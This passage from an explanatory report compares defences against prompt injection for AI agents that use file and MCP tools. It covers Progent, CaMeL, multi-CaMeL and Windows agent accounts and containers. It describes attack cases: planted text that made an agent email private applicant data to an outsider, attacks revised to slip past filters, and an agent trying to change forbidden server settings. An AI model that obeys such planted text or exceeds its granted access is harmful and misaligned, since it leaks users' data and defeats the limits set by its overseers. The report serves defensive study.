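| None | 28.3% | 72.0% | 87.0% |
| Progent | 5.4% | 70.2% | 82.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.4% | 37.0% | 40.4% |
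| Kairos | 1.3% | 76.5% | 84.6% |

*SecureClaw* (2026), which also presents a rival system, found a similar trade-off. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while Progent completed 59. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49 tasks. CaMeL's policies blocked at least 17 of the others, and another 22 failed because the model had written a poor plan, which a stronger model might avoid.

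Progent's 1.0% is probably too optimistic for other models. *Kairos* reports 5.4%, and *NOMOS* measured 5.6% when it ran Progent on the banking tasks with an open model.

#### Attackers who revise their text

A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model revised each planted text over six rounds, using only the number of times the text had worked. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the revised attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time. PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions, had stopped every fixed attack but let 28.0% of the revised ones through. With Progent, 7.7% of the revised attacks succeeded.

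CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but on four of the five models it reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks more than any other defence did. Progent reduced that rate by at most seven percentage points. Both have an advantage over a filter because they can block the call an attack needs without recognising the attack.

### Results on MCP servers and with several agents

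Shi and colleagues also moved AgentDojo's tools onto MCP servers and connected them to three existing products, LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the coding agent OpenHands. With Progent in place, attacks succeeded about 1% of the time. In a team of one coordinator and six specialist agents, a single policy for the whole team stopped more than 95% of the attacks that succeeded without it.

Progent can run as a proxy in front of the servers, so users don't have to modify the application. But calls to an application's built-in file tools don't pass through the proxy, so the developer has to add Progent to the application itself to cover them.

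CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system in which a coordinator asked one agent for job applicants' details and told another to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. Each agent used CaMeL. An instruction planted in the applicant database ended up in the summary, which the coordinator included in its request to the second agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it planned an extra step and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

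Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately:

```
CaMeL:        sending_agent("Send this to Julie: " + summary)
multi-CaMeL:  sending_agent("Send the attached text to Julie",
                            data = summary)
```

The sending agent's planning model sees the instruction but not the data. The program that runs the plans rejects any instruction containing text that came from a tool.

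Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL and multi-CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked runs for each model and set-up. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, since the other three models resisted nearly all these attacks even without CaMeL.

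On the multi-step industrial tasks in AssetOpsBench, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. Better planning models evidently make the design more practical. None of these tests used rules about who may receive data, though, so they don't show how many more tasks such rules would block.

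#### Secrets in permitted messages

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) tested permissions for individual calls on existing MCP servers, including Playwright. The permissions stopped unauthorised writes, but they did not stop an agent from sending secrets as ordinary text to a permitted destination. Progent has the same weakness when Alex's task requires the accounts.

Liu's system gives the agent a reference to a sensitive file instead of its text. When the agent passes the reference to another tool, the system checks whether that tool may receive the file. The system blocked every leak Liu tried through these references and added only about 0.3 milliseconds to copying a file. It depends on someone having labelled the file correctly. It would also work poorly for Alex's second request, because a model can't compare a quote with accounts it isn't allowed to read.

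Such leaks are common when agents use several servers. *MCPHunt* (2026) found that agents moved data between MCP servers against the study's policy in 11.5% to 41.3% of cases across five models. A guard that tracked the data reduced the rate in a pilot that covered only one model.

### Who writes the policies and labels

Progent's model can write a policy for each task so that users don't have to, but they still have to judge any change it proposes that would loosen the policy. Hand-written policies can be stricter, but they are easy to get wrong. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a rule that looked for a message's recipient in fields with names such as `recipient` and `to`. AgentDojo's email tool uses `recipients`, `cc` and `bcc`, so the rule missed all three.

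CaMeL needs more preparation. Someone has to specify how far to trust each tool's output and who may read it, and write policies for the risky calls. The planning model also needs an exact description of what each tool returns, because it writes the program before seeing any results. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison because CaMeL's policies were specific to another benchmark. The study also left out ROPE, a related system, because it would have needed new rules and tracking code for 349 test environments.

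Widely shared servers could reduce this work, because one carefully tested description of the filesystem server's tools could serve everyone who uses the same version. Each user would still have to say which folders are private. Remote servers are harder, since outsiders can't see what happens to the data inside them. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) proposes data-flow controls for MCP tools. It gives replies from remote servers the most restrictive labels, which causes some legitimate tasks to fail.

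That study also points out that data-flow rules do not stop a harmful request that carries no data, such as a command to delete a file. Rules on individual calls can block such a request, so an agent with access to valuable files may need both kinds of rules.

The controls also take time and computing power. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was significantly slower than simpler defences, partly because it writes long programs. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, a version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as an undefended agent. A version of Fides, another data-flow system, used 29.6 times as many because it called its planner at every step.

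### When the next step depends on the file

Alex may want the agent to take instructions from a file, for example by doing everything on a to-do list. If someone else can add to the list, neither design can distinguish the items Alex wants done from the others by their wording alone.

Ma and colleagues found that such open-ended requests are the most dangerous. Under the fixed attacks, GPT-4o-mini with no defence obeyed planted text in 87.5% of cases when the file determined the action, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two more specific kinds of request. Progent kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind, often by restricting the agent to read-only tools. If an item on the to-do list requires sending an email, Progent has to widen the policy, and Alex has to decide whether the request came from a genuine item or a planted one.

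CaMeL's planning model has to prepare for every possible action before it sees the list. It can write branches, such as one for a quote under a certain price and another for a higher quote. The file then determines which branch runs, but it can't add a step that the model didn't plan for. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the failed tasks to plans that CaMeL had fixed too early.

When a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the request determines the action, but the amount and account number may come from the file containing the bill. A strict policy would block the payment because both values came from an untrusted document. The user could approve it after seeing the details, which makes sense for a payment but would be tiresome for every small step.

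*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets an agent keep calling tools after it reads untrusted text, but labels on that text limit which calls it may make. For example, the agent could open another harmless file that the text mentions, but could not send a private file to a stranger. This should allow more tasks than a fixed plan, provided the labels are right.

### Labels lost in a shared file

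CaMeL attaches its labels to values in a running program. Suppose the agent saves its comparison of the quote and the accounts to Alex's notes, and a week later a code editor reads the notes through its own copy of the filesystem server. The labels recorded that part of the text came from the supplier and that only Alex may read it, but the saved file doesn't include that information.

The editor can protect its plans by treating everything from the filesystem server as untrusted. It then doesn't matter who wrote each sentence, but the editor may also refuse to use an email address that Alex wrote. Secrecy is harder to restore, because if the editor assumes the notes are harmless, it may send the figures to someone else, and if it treats every file as private, it will block many ordinary messages.

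*MemLineage* (2026) proposes storing the label with each entry in an agent's memory, so that the label persists across sessions. For shared files, every application would have to use the same label store and trust what the others had written there. An ordinary text editor would not use the store, so a label could become wrong as soon as Alex edited the file.

Even a system that keeps its labels has to decide whether they still apply after a model rewrites the text. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels can disappear when models paraphrase or combine material, but that treating everything derived from an untrusted source as untrusted could prevent much useful work. *SafeFlow* (2026) tracks data across several agents but relies partly on a model, so its decisions can vary from one run to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave agents that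 communicate through shared storage to future work.

For now, Alex can save anything based on the accounts to a folder that the editor's copy of the filesystem server isn't allowed to open.

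## Windows: file access for agents managed by the operating system

A user can keep a code editor's agent out of a folder more reliably if the operating system can distinguish the agent from the user. Usually it can't, because agents run under the user's own account. Since late 2025, Microsoft has been adding features to Windows 11 that give an agent its own account, offer it built-in file tools, and ask the user before it opens personal folders. The server that provides these tools comes with Windows, so users don't have to add a configuration entry for it.

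### What exists, and what is still in preview

Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced public previews of an on-device registry and two built-in tool servers. Agents on the computer can search the registry for tool servers, which Microsoft calls agent connectors. One built-in connector changes Windows settings, and the other, the File Explorer connector, works with files.

The File Explorer connector has eleven tools, according to Microsoft's documentation. Five only read, for example by searching folders or extracting text from PDFs and Office documents. The other six create, edit, move, zip or unzip files and folders. None of the tools deletes files, but an edit can still destroy a file's contents. The tools can access the Documents, Desktop, Downloads, Music, Pictures and Videos folders, as well as the computer's public folders.

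A registry listing published by Origin shows the connector among Windows' system apps, so Microsoft can presumably fix it through a Windows update. That should avoid the old copies that `npx` and `uvx` can leave behind.

The features have reached different stages:

| Feature | Default | Latest documented status |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and File Explorer connector | Supplied with Windows, but file access needs permission | Prerelease, May 2026 |
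| Agent accounts and workspaces | Off | Preview, December 2025 |
| Microsoft Execution Containers | Used only where a developer or administrator sets them up | Released, 7 October 2026 |

The first two may have progressed since then. Windows 11 26H2, which Microsoft began distributing on 29 September 2026, includes administrator settings for connectors, according to TecnoAndroid's *Windows 11 26H2*. That suggests Microsoft is preparing connectors for general use, but Microsoft can release a setting before the feature it controls. In October, Mynavi News' *Windows 11のAI機能を無効化できない？* (2026) noted that Microsoft's documentation still listed some AI policies as applying to preview versions of Windows.

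### One request for a user's documents

Suppose Alex asks an agent to summarise a report in the Documents folder. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a support page last updated on 5 December 2025, describes the parts of the process, which fit together like this:

1. An administrator turns on the setting "Experimental agentic features". This enables it for everyone who uses the computer.
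2. Windows creates an account for the agent and a workspace, which is a separate Windows session with its own desktop. The agent can work there while Alex does something else.
3. The agent finds the File Explorer connector in the registry. Windows asks Alex whether the agent may use it, then runs the connector inside the workspace.
4. The agent asks for the report. Its account doesn't yet have access to Alex's Documents folder, so Windows asks for Alex's consent.
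5. If Alex agrees, Windows gives the agent's account access to the folder, and the connector returns the text.

Alex can change the answer later on a settings page for that agent, which offers "Allow always", "Ask every time" and "Never allow".

The separate account also makes the records more useful. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that actions that start from Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, run under the agent's account, which distinguishes them from the user's own. The registry also lets users and administrators log exchanges between agents and tool servers, according to Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft wants Windows to be able to verify agents' actions with a log that reveals tampering, but the support page lists this as a principle and doesn't explain how a user would read the log.

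### Six folders, one answer

Consent is separate for each agent, and each decision covers all six personal folders. The support page documents this for preview builds from 26100.7344 onwards. It describes no way to allow access to Documents but refuse access to Pictures, and the access it describes is read and write.

The first preview gave users less control. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025) reported in November that the new setting would give agents access to people's most-used folders and let them run in the background. The site's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) said in December that the documentation had implied agents would get this access automatically once the setting was on. After the site asked for a statement, Microsoft updated the documentation to describe a consent step.

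The problem seems to have been the early design, not just unclear wording. According to the support page, the consent question came with the later builds, and the only other way to limit access to the folders is to turn the whole setting off. The critics were right about that design, and Microsoft fixed the part they objected to most.

#### One agent using another's access

Separate accounts work well against this problem. If Alex lets a research agent open the six folders, the code editor's agent still has to ask for access. Windows identifies each agent by the account its process runs under, so it doesn't rely on a name that the agent supplies. This helps even with a server that doesn't identify its callers, as long as each agent's copy of the server runs under that agent's account.

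The separation is incomplete because agent accounts can open any folder that every signed-in user can open, including the public ones. Two agents with consent can also read and change the same files, so planted text can still pass between them.

Many agents don't use these accounts at all, which is the larger gap. If Alex adds the filesystem server to Claude Desktop using the tutorial's entry, the server still runs under Alex's own account, so Windows never shows the consent question.

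#### Planted text in a permitted file

Microsoft warns on the support page that "malicious content embedded in UI elements or documents can override agent instructions", and lists data theft and malware installation among the possible results. Asking for consent to all six folders at once does little to prevent this. A stranger's file is likely to arrive in Downloads, and Alex is likely to keep the accounts in Documents, but a single approval gives the agent access to both. Alex may be thinking only of the report when Windows asks for consent. Afterwards, Windows can't distinguish Alex's requests from those prompted by a downloaded quote.

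The agent's account does limit the damage. The attack in which Claude installed a login key should fail because Alex's SSH keys are normally outside the six folders. Even if the connector had the filesystem server's old link flaw, the account would still lack permission to open the key folder.

Write access can still lead to harm outside the workspace. If Alex keeps a Git project in Documents, an agent that can edit the project's settings could use Cyata's method to make Git run a command under Alex's account.

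Microsoft could reduce both dangers by letting users choose a single folder and making it read-only by default. Meanwhile, Alex can select "Never allow" and copy the report to a public folder, which the agent can already open. Other people and agents on the computer could open the report there too, so this suits only documents that aren't private.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Developers can set much narrower limits with Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced as an early preview in June. Microsoft's October release announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent may change the site's code and read the live server's settings but may not change those settings. If the agent tries to change them to finish faster, the container should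 block the attempt. The policy is outside the agent's control, so the agent can't give itself more access.

For Alex's report, a policy might look like this, with field names from a June sample on GitHub:

```json
{
  "filesystem": {
    "readonlyPaths": ["C:\\Users\\alex\\Documents\\reports"],
    "readwritePaths": ["C:\\Users\\alex\\Documents\\summaries"]
  },
  "network": { "allowOutbound": false }
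}
```

A file server running under this policy could read the reports and save summaries, but it couldn't open the accounts, change a report or contact an outside address. As with AgentBound, planted text in a report could still spoil a summary or lead the model to misuse its other tools.

MXC offers four types of container, according to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*. Process containers are the lightest and suit short jobs such as running generated code. Session containers give the agent its own account, desktop and clipboard for longer work. A third type runs Linux tools on Windows. The fourth, which is still experimental, uses small virtual machines for the riskiest jobs.

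#### How the containers enforce a policy

*MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) examines the source code of the June preview. To start a process container on Windows, MXC gave the program a restricted identity with almost no access, then granted it the file and network access listed in the policy. In the standard method, MXC created the program in a paused state and applied limits, such as on clipboard use, before letting it run. The program also received a fresh set of environment variables, so it couldn't inherit an API key from the application that started it.

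A session container instead created a new Windows account and shared the requested folders with it. Sharing a folder also shared everything below it, so the code refused requests for whole drives and important system folders. It recognised these by the text of their paths, but the developers noted in a comment that some alternative spellings would get through. The filesystem server's path check faced the same kind of ambiguity. The container's requests came from the application setting it up, so the filter mainly guarded against a carelessly written policy. The developers called the filter a stopgap until Windows could grant narrower access.

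In June, the project's notes included a warning that no MXC profile "should be treated as security boundaries currently". Microsoft released the system four months later, so the warning and the filter may not apply to the current version. Holmwood explained how the isolation was built but did not test whether it would withstand an attack.

#### Whether they cover other companies' tool servers

Tool servers can run in MXC containers, but only if somebody sets them up to do so. Microsoft's announcement says developers can use MXC for generated code, plugins, tools, the program that runs the agent, or the whole agent. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported in July that GitHub's command-line coding agent already used MXC to limit what generated code can do. A tool server connected to that agent may still run outside a container.

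Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's own session, while its tool calls "can" run in containers. If the developer puts only generated code in a container, a filesystem server started separately keeps all of Alex's permissions, as it does with Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands. Putting the whole agent in a container should also limit the local servers it starts, though one broad policy would again cover them all.

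Windows protects the tool servers in its registry separately. By default, it contains them and gives them their own identity and audit trail, according to *Enable or Disable Reducing Protections for Agent Connectors in Windows 11*, a tutorial on the Windows 11 Forum. Users can weaken these protections, as the title suggests. Someone whose server stops working in the workspace may well weaken them instead of finding out which permission the server lacks.

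MXC offers developers a better way to find out which permissions a program needs. According to Clubic, a learning mode blocks and records forbidden operations, while a permissive mode records them but allows them. The developer can then add the missing permissions. These records are available only for process containers on Windows. They need careful review because, if text planted by an attacker caused one of the recorded requests, approving the whole list will give the attacker that access.

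### What administrators and home users can control

Companies get more control than individuals. TecnoAndroid reports that in Windows 11 26H2, administrators can turn connectors off and specify which host applications may connect to which tool servers. They can also set how long a user's consent to an agent's capability lasts, from one hour to a year, with a default of 30 days. If administrators set no connection rules, an application can connect to a server once the user agrees. According to Microsoft's policy documentation from April 2026, the user is likewise in control by default.

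A shorter consent period removes permissions that users have forgotten about, but it gives little protection from planted text, which may cause harm with only one call. A connection rule can give more protection. For example, a company could let an agent that reads strangers' email use a calendar server but not the File Explorer connector, so an instruction in a message couldn't reach the user's files through that connector.

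Microsoft says that Entra, its identity service, will soon help distinguish agents' activity from people's, and that administrators will be able to manage MXC containers centrally. According to Clubic, administrators will be able to set their own limits on process containers, regardless of what the developer allowed. That would help when a developer requests too much access, which is also a problem with AgentBound's manifests.

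According to Mynavi News, the website Neowin found that the three new agent policies were missing from the Home and Pro editions of Windows, and it criticised Microsoft for leaving home users with fewer controls. Neowin's writer objected less to the AI features than to users' inability to adjust them. Mynavi News points out that a missing policy doesn't always mean a user can't turn a feature off, and the support page does describe a file setting for each agent.

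Neowin's complaint is still fair for the connection rules. Alex can refuse an agent access to the six folders, but someone with Windows Home has no supported policy for limiting which application may use which server. Small companies often use Pro, and they may have private customer files but nobody assigned to review agents' permissions.

### The same request on a Mac or Linux

Process containers also work on macOS, where MXC uses Seatbelt, and on Linux, where it uses bubblewrap, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. Anthropic's sandbox runtime uses the same tools. Session containers, which use separate agent accounts, are available only on Windows.

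Holmwood wrote in June that each maker of coding agents had built its own isolation, and that no operating system maker had yet offered a native system for agents. So if Alex sends the same request on a Mac or Linux computer, the limits on the filesystem server depend heavily on the application and any sandbox Alex adds. Windows has the advantage of separate agent accounts and a consent question that doesn't depend on the application. But against planted text, a sandbox on any of these systems that opens one folder read-only protects Alex better than the Windows consent question, which opens six folders for reading and writing.
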